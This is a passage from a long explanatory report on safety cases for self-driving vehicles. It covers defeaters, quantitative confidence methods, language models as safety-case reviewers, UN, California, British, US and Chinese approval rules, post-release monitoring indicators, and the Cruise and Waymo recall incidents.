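If authors tend to look for support, one remedy is to make searching for objections part of their job. Bloomfield and Rushby say in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that the case should record defeaters and how they were handled, alongside the claims and evidence. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), developers can also write counterclaims and whole counter-cases. On the shuttle project, one engineer would spend a day arguing that the detector is unsafe in rain.

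Bloomfield and Rushby also want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This keeps the author from hiding a doubtful leap in the middle of the argument, and it leaves most of the uncertainty at the bottom, where evidence supports a claim and each piece of evidence has to pass a threshold of credibility.

A reviewer can judge this by comparing how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the network failed once in 100,000 encounters, as the earlier claim required, the probability of a clean record across the 3,000 recordings in real rain would be 97%. If it failed ten times as often, the probability would still be 74%. The ratio is only 1.3, so the recordings hardly help to distinguish an acceptable network from one that is ten times too dangerous. They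 are much stronger evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, which would give a clean record a probability of about 10⁻¹³.

The search for defeaters can stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) don't require developers to resolve every known defeater before release, because they accept that this isn't possible in an uncertain world. For instance, a system that tolerates two faults might one day have three. Developers record the unresolved defeaters as residual doubts and assess them.

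Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the parts of six published cases. The cases contain an average of 144 claims and 99 defeaters, and five of the six also list between 7 and 37 residual defeaters each.

A weakness of the rule is that nobody can show that a search for defeaters was thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby tie confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters developers have dealt with, but a team can answer 100 easy ones and still overlook umbrellas. A reviewer should therefore ask who looked for the defeaters, how long they spent and whether anything changed as a result. In the rain example, the search led to a retrained network, new recordings and a limit on the service.

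### Assurance 2.0 for self-driving vehicles

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving technology company Wayve, try to make the search for gaps more systematic. They apply Assurance 2.0 to end-to-end driving models, but object that it offers no standard way to break down a claim, so safety case authors can't tell whether they have covered everything.

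The template divides the work in three steps. The first splits the top claim into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. The second splits each of these into the stages of its own lifecycle. The third is to consider, at every stage, six factors from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Engineers enter the results in spreadsheets, and software can draw the diagrams from them.

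For the claim about rain, "measurement" might lead someone to ask how the engineers counted their 300,000 encounters, and "environment" might lead them to consider the drops on the lens. Six headings can't guarantee a complete set of arguments, although Chen and colleagues present the framework as a way to reach one. An author who writes "300,000 encounters, no failures" under "measurement" has responded to the heading but missed the problem, as can happen with the prompts in UL 4600. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 still has trouble with confirmation bias and with measuring confidence, managing residual doubts and handling defeaters in practice.

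### Numbers for confidence

A reviewer who has finished all five steps may still be asked how confident they are. Some researchers want to calculate this confidence. The analyst scores each piece of evidence, and a formula carries the scores up the diagram to the top claim.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA and published a journal version in 2017. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which can represent a lack of knowledge separately from disbelief. The last takes a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's worked example and then looked for changes to it that would produce an implausible answer. They found such changes for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no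 worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit the test.

One of their examples is an argument that engineers have dealt with all 21 hazards of a system. A technique based on Dempster–Shafer theory scores how sufficient the support for the top claim is, from 0 to 1:

| Version of the argument | Score for the top claim |
| --- | --- |
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
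| Almost no support for one hazard | 0.765 |
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards, but a poor operating history | 0.777 |
| Almost no support for one hazard, with 19 of the others written as a single hazard | 0.079 |

In the second row, the score for the unsupported hazard falls from 0.80 to 0.05, yet the top claim's score barely changes because the good evidence for other hazards hides the gap. The last row describes the same system and evidence as the second, but the top claim's score is much lower because the hazards are grouped differently.

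Elementary probability gives a useful check on such results. If a claim requires all its sub-claims to be true, and sub-claim *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the probability *P* that they all hold satisfies

1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ *P* ≤ min(*p*ᵢ)

however the sub-claims depend on each other. With four sub-claims at 95% each, *P* lies between 80% and 95%. With one sub-claim at 5%, *P* can't exceed 5%, so a result of 0.765 would be impossible if the scores were probabilities. The check is less helpful at the other end. For 100 sub-claims at 99% each, the lower limit is zero.

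Another technique gave 89% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst had 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut that 85% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86%. A third technique judges a hazard log by a questionnaire about matters such as independence and workshop attendance, so two incompetent engineers could earn the log a very high score by working independently and attending every workshop.

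Graydon and Holloway accept that these cases may be rare and that the techniques may usually work, but they found little evidence for this. In the only experiment, 31 master's students rated argument steps on a five-point scale. When students rated the same step twice, their two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, and the technique's ratings differed from the students' by about as much. The researchers had used the students' answers both to set the technique's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but none of them had data on whether it did.

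Bloomfield and Rushby avoid some of these problems by calculating probabilities only after judging the argument sound. They use the numbers mainly for less critical systems and for residual doubts. For the shuttle, reviewers following this approach could not use a high score to excuse the defeater about repeated crossings.

The work involved is a further objection, and Diemert and Weber estimate it for three methods:

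| Method | Decisions in a typical case | Decisions in the worst case | Hours in a typical case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |

The figures are for an argument with about 350 elements. Diemert and Weber, who developed Certus, calculated the hours without timing anybody. They assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how belief passes up the diagram. With 132 pieces of evidence, the five-minute judgements account for 11 of the 13 hours estimated for Certus. Dempster–Shafer takes twice as long mainly because it requires two of these five-minute judgements for each piece of evidence. If the second judgement took no extra time, the method would need about 15 hours.

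Five minutes would also be too short to discover that 300,000 encounters came from 3,000 crossings. If a reviewer spent an hour on each piece of evidence, the evidence review would take 132 hours with any of the methods, so the choice of formula would make little difference to the total.

### Whether safety cases work

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues found a large literature on how to structure, review and formalise them, but very little research on whether the method as a whole works, and no programme to test its supporters' claims. They add that one could question other safety activities in the same way. HSE's offshore survey from the 1990s, which measured opinions, is still among the better evidence.

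It would be difficult to test directly whether a more convincing safety case makes a system safer. Accidents are rare, companies keep most safety cases confidential, and a company that writes a good case probably does other things well too. Graydon and Holloway suggest collecting a historical record and checking whether systems with more convincing cases had fewer accidents. They also propose giving the same argument to several people to see whether they reach similar verdicts, which a research group could do without waiting for an accident.

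Little is also known about what practitioners think. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four common criticisms: too little guidance on building an argument, confirmation bias, dependence on a good regulatory culture, and failure to deal with uncertainty. In a more recent survey cited by Diemert and Weber, practitioners named the extra work as a key barrier to using formal methods of assessing confidence. Reviewers who have no time for such methods can still look for defeaters without using scores or formulas.

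### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models could take over some of this work. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites an attempt to generate a safety case for Baidu's Apollo driving system and several studies in which models look for defeaters. Two of these studies used GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, so their results may be weak evidence about current models. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) aims to automate the review of whole cases in GSN.

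An experiment that tests a model as a reviewer should report both the share of real gaps the model misses and the share of its objections that are worthless. Suppose engineers plant 20 faults in a copy of the shuttle's safety case, and the model raises 200 objections, 16 of which each identify a different planted fault. The model has missed a fifth of the faults, and somebody has to read the other 184 objections, which takes about 15 hours at five minutes each. Reading them could still be worthwhile if a few identify real gaps that nobody planted. Scoring the model only against defeaters that people had already found would count those few objections as errors.

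Using a model to draft the argument is riskier, because an engineer who asks for a finished argument skips the preparation that Wilkinson values most. A model could produce in an afternoon as much paperwork as the Nimrod team produced in four years. If the developer then uses the same model to review the draft, the review may miss the same flaws that the draft did. It is safer for people to write the argument and use the model to look for objections, since they can dismiss a bad objection in a few minutes, but a bad argument may go unnoticed until somebody is hurt.

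## Submitting the safety case to a regulator

After answering its own reviewers, the shuttle's developer may also have to convince an authority that can keep the shuttle off the road. Whether anyone outside the company reads the safety case before the first passenger boards depends on the country. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, contrasts two systems. European Union members use type approval, which requires an authority to test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply with the regulations.

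On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body for vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules on automated driving systems that share a technical foundation. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and is meant for type approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), countries that apply a UN Regulation are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals, while a GTR is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into national law.

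Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) sent them formal notice on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate, about a month after the article appeared.

### What the UN rules require

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is the set of policies and procedures it uses to control risk over the vehicle's whole life. Internal and external auditors examine this system periodically, looking at the company more than at the vehicle. At the shuttle's developer, an auditor might pick the log entry about the woman under an umbrella and ask who read it, who decided to retrain the network, and who could have stopped the service in the meantime.

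The safety case covers the vehicle. It has to show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and is free from unreasonable risk, a standard with no numerical limit. The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, including the roads, weather, lighting and other road users. The shuttle's developer could take most of this description from Context C1.

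Evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real traffic, and the authority can question the test environment as well as the results. An amendment to the GTR listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The shuttle's developer would then have to state that its artificial rain leaves no drops on the lens, so the authority would not have to discover this in a test report.

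In the compliance assessment, the authority reviews all this material and may ask for demonstrations or further tests. If it refuses approval, the manufacturer can't sell the vehicle in a type-approval market. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and update the hazards in its safety case with what it learns. The vehicles must also record safety data that investigators can retrieve.

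The assessment provisions in Regulation 185 do not yet match its requirements exactly. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper listing requirements that have no assessment provision and assessment provisions that have no requirement, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents. An authority could approve a vehicle without checking a requirement that has no assessment provision, and a manufacturer could fairly ask why it has to pass an assessment that matches no requirement.

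### Why there are so few pass marks

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). Most performance requirements are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (quoted by Sidley).

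The European Union justified this approach in its 2022 regulation by citing the complexity of automated driving systems. Because of this complexity, performance requirements and tests need to be supplemented by documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates safety in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's life.

A fixed test might reveal little about a system like the shuttle. Suppose an authority required 100 track crossings without a missed pedestrian. Before retraining, the network failed in one low-sun crossing out of 1,000, so it would have passed this test about 90% of the time with the sun straight ahead, and almost certainly in ordinary daylight. A developer who knew the test in advance could also train the network on pictures of the test dummy.

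Fixed tests have an advantage over safety cases because they should give every authority the same answer. Two authorities could read the shuttle's safety case and disagree about whether 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour is strict enough. A draft passage of the UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. It does not treat any single approach as better, so it would not settle such a disagreement.

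For a learned component, the drafters' choice is still better, because no affordable set of tests could establish the failure rate that matters. But a few fixed tests would be useful as a minimum. A vehicle that hits a dummy on a dry track should not get approval, however good its safety case is. The UN rules allow confirmatory track tests, which can serve this purpose.

### The guidance document

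The *Guidance and Interpretation Document* is meant to make authorities more consistent. It explains the requirements and gives examples of suitable evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the May draft introduces no new obligations. At a meeting in Brussels in July 2026, experts worked through nearly 60 requests for changes.

Regulation 185 should take effect about two months before the guidance could be adopted, so the first applicants and authorities will probably work from the draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that GRVA, the working party responsible for automated vehicles, asked for the text to go to the World Forum in November 2026 for discussion and in March 2027 for possible adoption. Some countries had wanted the guidance sooner, but others thought a faster schedule could disrupt their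 national consultations.

### Who is qualified to read the case

The shuttle's rain report was weak because its 300,000 test encounters came from only 3,000 crossings. An inspector who has spent a career on brakes and headlamps might not notice this, or know why it matters. The authority needs people who understand statistics and machine learning, and the companies it regulates want to hire the same people.

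In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether Regulation 185's provision on the competence of approval authorities also applies to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom replied that it applies only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This is practical, since dozens of countries would struggle to find enough experts. But if one authority misses the flaw in the rain report, the others may accept the shuttle without looking at the report.

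The review is even harder when a supplier provides part of the system. A British paper considers whether a driving system could get its own approval, separate from the vehicle's. One audit could then cover several types of vehicle. But the paper warns that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If the shuttle's network came from a supplier with such an approval, the shuttle's developer might never learn that the training data contained few umbrellas.

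Two other papers from October 2026 deal directly with machine learning. Japan wants the UN group to consider specific requirements for end-to-end driving models, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce and investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands proposes an audited "AI management system" that would cover data, model development, testing and changes. Regulators would then not need test procedures for particular AI products, and they would not have to reapprove a vehicle after each model update.

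The Dutch proposal would save a lot of work for a developer that retrains its network every six months, but it would rely heavily on the audit. A company can follow a good procedure and still produce a network that detects fewer wheelchair users than the last one, and under this proposal no authority would necessarily check the new network before it was used to carry passengers. A second group of UN experts has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, and its topics include end-to-end systems.

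### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also prepare a structured safety case covering the hardware, software and operations.

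The mileage is useful for finding common faults but is weak evidence about rare ones. If the shuttle averages 10 miles an hour (an invented figure), it covers 50,000 miles in 5,000 operating hours and has about 500 critical encounters. If it fails in none of them, the zero-failure bound is 3/500, or 6 × 10⁻³ per encounter, which is 6,000 times the limit in G2. A shuttle that failed in one encounter out of 1,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through all 500 without a failure. Approval therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case.

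The California DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the manufacturer must show how its evidence supports the case but need not submit all of the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department also removed the word "completed" from its definition, because manufacturers keep refining a safety case while the system is in use.

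The DMV also dropped an earlier draft's reference to "compliance with" standards, reasoning that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. Manufacturers must instead state which standards, methods and best practices they applied. The shuttle's developer could name ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, and another company could name a different set.

The rules also mention "AI safety", which the department describes as addressing risks unique to machine learning. The department put the phrase in lower case to show that it doesn't refer to a particular standard. Manufacturers can't satisfy this requirement with functional safety documents alone, but they have a lot of freedom to decide what to write.

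The department understandably accepts a description, since test logs could overwhelm a small team and a company could hide a problem by submitting everything. But the flaw in the shuttle's rain tests was in the report. A description might truthfully state that the network handled 300,000 encounters in heavy rain without a failure, giving a reader no reason to doubt it. The rules let the DMV demand specific information about incidents on public roads, but by then somebody may already be hurt. It would help if reviewers picked a few claims in each application and asked for the complete evidence behind them.

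Instead of refusing a permit, the department can limit a fleet's size, speed or location, or the weather in which it operates. After reading about the umbrella, for instance, it could allow the shuttle to run only in dry weather until the developer had new evidence.

Shuttles and other vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more when fully loaded may not normally carry passengers. The exception covers vehicles under 14,001 pounds that hold at most 15 people, including the attendant, if a public body or university runs or partners in the service.

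### What counts as a failure in testing

Until now, companies testing in California had to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the automated mode switched off, even as a precaution. The DMV concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. A cautious safety driver would make a good system look bad. Companies now report hard braking, vehicles that get stuck, and cases in which the test driver takes over because of a system failure that affects the driving task.

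The DMV defines such a failure as a "malfunction or degradation" that prevents the system from driving reliably. Missing a pedestrian against low sun, a case ISO 21448 covers, arguably involves neither. If a safety driver brakes gently for the missed pedestrian, the company could read the rule as not requiring a report. The DMV would then lose some of the most informative events in the test phase, so it should make clear that missed detections count as failures.

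### Great Britain

In Britain, the developer will have to meet both international and national requirements. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to be central to the technical requirements for approval. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds British rules on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use, so approval under Regulation 185 would not be enough to put the shuttle into service.

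The statement of safety principles sets the standard for authorisation, and its draft uses a reference driver close to the UN's. A developer could probably use most of one safety case for both, but would have to add evidence where the British draft goes further, such as on the risk to particular groups of road users. For the shuttle, this would include the results for wheelchair users.

In July 2026, Gardner reported that the government still had to write the secondary legislation and guidance on type approval, authorisation, licensing and monitoring. Until it does, a developer can prepare the argument but can't know exactly what form the submission will take.

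### The United States and China

In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule in force for automated driving systems. Sidley thinks the government almost certainly won't copy the UN text into American regulations. Binding federal vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, and it is much harder to write an objective rule about whether an argument is convincing than one about braking distance. A federal safety case requirement might therefore need a new law or a narrower rule, such as one requiring every manufacturer to have a safety case with certain contents.

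The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for public comments on the draft GTR in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of a GTR. A member that can't must tell the World Forum why in writing.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and the new version may include a chapter on safety cases. The public docket opened on 31 July 2026 and is due to close a year later. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a separate project that examined how 81 existing safety standards apply to unconventional vehicles, including those with automated driving systems. Such work can remove obstacles to a shuttle without a steering wheel, but it does not assess whether the shuttle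 detects pedestrians.

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in Congress in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace state rules with a federal framework. If it displaced California's permits without an equivalent federal review, the shuttle could go into service without any official reading its safety case.

China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the national regulation is based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system. The added detail gives a reviewer clearer points to check, but a manufacturer would need extra evidence for China even if its safety case already satisfied the UN rules.

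### Independence and disclosure

The authorities differ in how much of the argument an outsider can test:

| Authority | What it receives | Who judges it | What happens if it is not satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type-approval authority under UN Regulation 185 | Safety case, management system and test evidence | The authority, with audits and further tests if needed | The manufacturer gets no approval to sell the vehicle |
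| California DMV | Description of the safety case, test mileage and operating data | The department | It refuses the permit or restricts the fleet |
| British government | Evidence of safety under the 2024 Act, in a form still to be settled | The authorities responsible for approval and authorisation | The vehicle may not operate as self-driving |
| NHTSA | No safety case before sale | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | There is no prior approval to refuse |

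Regulation 185 offers the most independence in principle, since the authority can examine the evidence behind the manufacturer's summary. But the manufacturer still produces nearly all of that evidence. An authority can repeat a track test but not years of data collection, so it depends on the company to reveal awkward results like the missed umbrella.

The public sees much less than regulators do. Under the UN rules, manufacturers send their reports to authorities, and Aurora's published argument and Waymo's safety statistics show how selective voluntary disclosure can be. Publication would bring in more reviewers. A disabled people's organisation, for example, might immediately ask how many wheelchair users were in the tests, a question an overworked official may not think of.

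Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some material secret. Training data and software are valuable, and a list of conditions in which the network fails could help somebody cause a crash. Developers may also record fewer residual doubts in the safety case if they know that lawyers will read them, which would make the document less useful to the regulator.

A sensible compromise would be to publish the acceptance criterion, the main claims, the excluded conditions, the results for each group of road users and the name of the assessor. The shuttle's developer could publish all of these without releasing any training images. Readers could then see, for instance, that safety in heavy rain depends on suspending the service.

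### What industry and safety advocates want changed

Manufacturers mostly object to duplication. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes their fear that countries with different rules could block vehicles developed for another market. OICA, the international carmakers' association, welcomed the UN rules for this reason but asked for more harmonisation. In September 2026, OICA and two other industry groups opposed a proposal to require the same authority to certify a company's management systems and approve its vehicles. They argued that a company dealing with several authorities would need two or three certificates for one management system.

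They have a point, because a second audit of the same procedures would probably find little that the first one missed. But a second reviewer of the safety case may think of an objection that the first one didn't, so some duplication there is worthwhile.

In California, companies persuaded the DMV to keep permits valid for two years and to drop a demand that operators of heavy trucks submit every route. The DMV accepted that route lists would be burdensome to maintain. It still kept driverless trucks off most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, but made the exceptions clearer.

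Safety advocates worry more about what the rules don't specify. The European Transport Safety Council had already objected to manufacturers choosing their own acceptance criteria. It has since joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in proposing stricter UN provisions on handing control back to a human. They want the system to keep the vehicle safe until the person is ready to drive, and to bring it to a safe stop if the person doesn't take over in time. These proposals would not affect the shuttle, which has no driver.

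Another group, Sentient Futures, asked GRVA to include animals in the definition of other road users. GRVA noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours, and some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the idea further. The definition determines whom the developer has to consider in a safety case.

The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). The European Commission has already proposed one addition, an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. If an update made every shuttle fail to detect people with umbrellas, the operator would need a way to stop all 100 vehicles before it next rained.

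## Keeping the safety case valid after release

An authority approves the shuttle based on an argument about one network on one set of streets, but the network and the streets will both change. A new school on the route could double the number of critical encounters and put the shuttle over its collision budget. Some assumptions, such as the estimate of how often late-running shuttles encounter low sun, may also have been wrong from the start. Retraining the network also replaces the component that most of the test evidence describes.

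Wagner and Carlan warn that a safety argument that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety. They want developers to update, review and publish the case after every safety-relevant change.

### Attaching an SPI to a claim

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is tied to a particular claim. Developers collect most of the evidence supporting the claim before an assessment, and they use the SPI to detect signs that the claim is false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging SPIs, such as crashes and traffic violations, from leading ones, such as the rate of perception failures. Lagging SPIs measure residual risk directly and apply to claims near the top of the argument. Leading SPIs apply to lower-level claims, and developers can start measuring them in simulation and road tests.

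The obvious lagging SPI for G2 is the number of pedestrian collisions caused by missed detections. The 100 shuttles run 500,000 hours a year, so the budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 0.05 collisions a year, and a single collision should trigger action. If the fleet exactly meets its budget, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% a year. But a fleet with ten times the budgeted collision rate still has a 61% chance of having no collisions in a year, and this SPI can raise an alarm only after a shuttle has hit somebody.

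A leading SPI can react sooner. Suppose again that there are 1,000 near misses for every collision, which turns the budget into a limit of 10⁻⁴ near misses per hour. A near miss here is an encounter in which the shuttle brakes too late to leave a set margin, or doesn't brake and the pedestrian gets clear. The developer counts them over periods of 40,000 operating hours, about a month for the whole fleet. At the limit, the expected count is μ = 10⁻⁴ × 40,000 = 4. If near misses are independent, the chance of counting *k* or more is:

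*P*(*N* ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μʲ ÷ *j*!, for *j* = 0 to *k* − 1

| Count that triggers action | False alarm in one period | At least one false alarm in a year | Alarm in one period if the rate is twice the limit | Alarm in one period if it is three times the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 5% | 48% | 55% | 91% |
| **10** | **0.8%** | **10%** | **28%** | **76%** |
| 12 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 54% |

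The developer could use two of these thresholds. At eight near misses, engineers review every recording, which takes little enough work that one or two unnecessary reviews every few years are acceptable. At ten, the operator also lowers the speed limit until the engineers have found the cause. The developer should decide on these responses before release, because after a bad month it will be easy to find reasons to wait for another month of data.

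The count of near misses must not depend on the network it checks. If the software logs a near miss only when the network eventually detects the pedestrian, the count omits every case in which the network never detects the pedestrian. The developer needs another source, such as a separate distance sensor, complaints from the public or people who review a sample of the video. The developer should also investigate any confirmed case in which the network never detected a pedestrian, whatever the monthly count.

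Assumptions are often easier to monitor than failures. In 40,000 hours, the fleet should have about 4,000 critical encounters. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of counting 4,200 or more is less than 1 in 1,000, so the developer can notice a 5% rise within a month. It would learn about the new school long before the extra encounters led to a collision.

### Updating the network

If the network is retrained to detect riders of a new kind of scooter, the developer first does a change-impact analysis, which means tracing the change through the safety case to find every claim and piece of evidence it could affect.

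| Claim | Status after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| The brakes stop the shuttle within the specified distance | The brake tests stand, provided that the new network takes no longer to process a frame |
| The monitor brakes after three missing messages | The evidence stands, because the monitor counts messages whatever they contain |
| The test encounters represent the route | Reopened, because the route survey may predate the scooters |
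| The labels are correct | Reopened for the new images |
| The developer tested the network that runs on the shuttle | Reopened in full |
| The error rates meet their limits | Reopened in full, including the results for wheelchair users, heavy rain and low sun |

The analysis also has to cover software that uses the network's output. If the new network detects pedestrians earlier but gives less stable positions for them, the planner may repeatedly apply and release the brakes, which tests of the network alone would not show.

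Next, engineers run the new network on every recorded failure, including the woman under the umbrella and the low-sun crossings. A failure that returns should block the release. The developer has probably trained on those recordings, so engineers also need new variations of each failure, with different people. They should then run the old and new networks on the same fresh encounters and examine each pedestrian whom only the new one misses, even if the overall miss rate has fallen.

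The new network can then run in shadow mode, processing live images on the shuttles while the old one still controls the brakes. A month in shadow mode covers about 4,000 critical encounters at no extra risk to pedestrians. If the network passes, perhaps five shuttles switch over first, which limits how many people a bad release can hurt. Those five have only about 200 critical encounters in a month, which is too few to confirm that the release is good. A fault that occurs in one encounter out of 100 has an 87% chance of appearing in that month, and one that occurs in one out of 1,000 has an 18% chance.

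The operator also needs a tested way to roll back to the old network, with its matching settings and maps, and someone on duty with the authority to do so. The old network doesn't detect the scooters, so rolling back may also require restricting the service.

### What earlier mileage is worth

Developers would like to count the hours driven by earlier versions, and much of that record does carry over. The brakes, the depot and the control room are the same. The dispute is about the network. Suppose earlier versions completed a million operating hours without a collision, or 100,000 critical encounters, and the new one has completed its first six months, or 25,000 encounters, equally cleanly. If every failure to detect a pedestrian in time leads to a collision, the zero-failure bound gives:

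| Credit for earlier versions | Encounters counted | Upper limit on failures per encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Half | 75,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Full | 125,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even full credit leaves the limit 24 times above the required 10⁻⁶. Giving half credit sounds like a prudent compromise, but it has no clear justification. If retraining has introduced a fault that strikes in one encounter out of 1,000, none of the old hours say anything about it. In general,

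*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + *d*

where *d* is the share of encounters in which the new network fails and the old one would have succeeded. Earlier mileage limits only the first term. To limit *d*, the developer has to test the new network.

Old mileage is therefore most useful as test material. If the operator has kept recordings of the 100,000 encounters, engineers can replay them through the new network. If it detects every pedestrian in time, the upper limit is 3 × 10⁻⁵, without assuming that the two networks are alike. This works only if the developer didn't train on those recordings and the streets still look much the same. The archive must also include encounters that the old network missed, which is another reason to log them by independent means.

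### Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the taxi hit her, then dragged her during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) puts the distance at 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

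The failed claim was about the fallback. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes a subsystem that detected collisions and chose a response, in many cases pulling over out of traffic and in others staying put. Pulling over is safer only if nobody is under the vehicle, but the software had lost track of the pedestrian. The corresponding claim in the shuttle's safety case is the part of G5 about reaching a safe state.

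Cruise learned of the failure from the crash itself. Its remote-assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise did not volunteer this information to the authorities. A claim about operations therefore also failed, because an organisation can't correct its safety case if the people who see the evidence don't pass it on.

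Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* of 2 November 2023 covers 950 driverless systems. The affected software dated back to October 2021, so the flaw may have been present for two years. Cruise said in a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had written an update to fix the problem and installed it in its supervised test fleet. The company also dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%.

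Collisions of this kind are too rare for a monthly count to have helped much. A more useful safety performance indicator (SPI) would flag every case, in simulation or on the road, in which a vehicle moves after an impact before anyone has confirmed where the people involved are. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging.

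### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stay stopped for a school bus while its stop signals are on. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software had long included features to keep its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting vehicle was blocking the bus, and the vehicle moved off.

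A change in another part of the software had made a claim about driving behaviour false. An impact analysis that stopped at the prediction component would have missed this. The older releases had not shown the behaviour, which is also a good reason not to give a new release automatic credit for miles driven on earlier ones.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, but the company recognised its significance only later. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 30 October, a Waymo committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. In December, Waymo recalled the earlier software on 3,067 vehicles.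 It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

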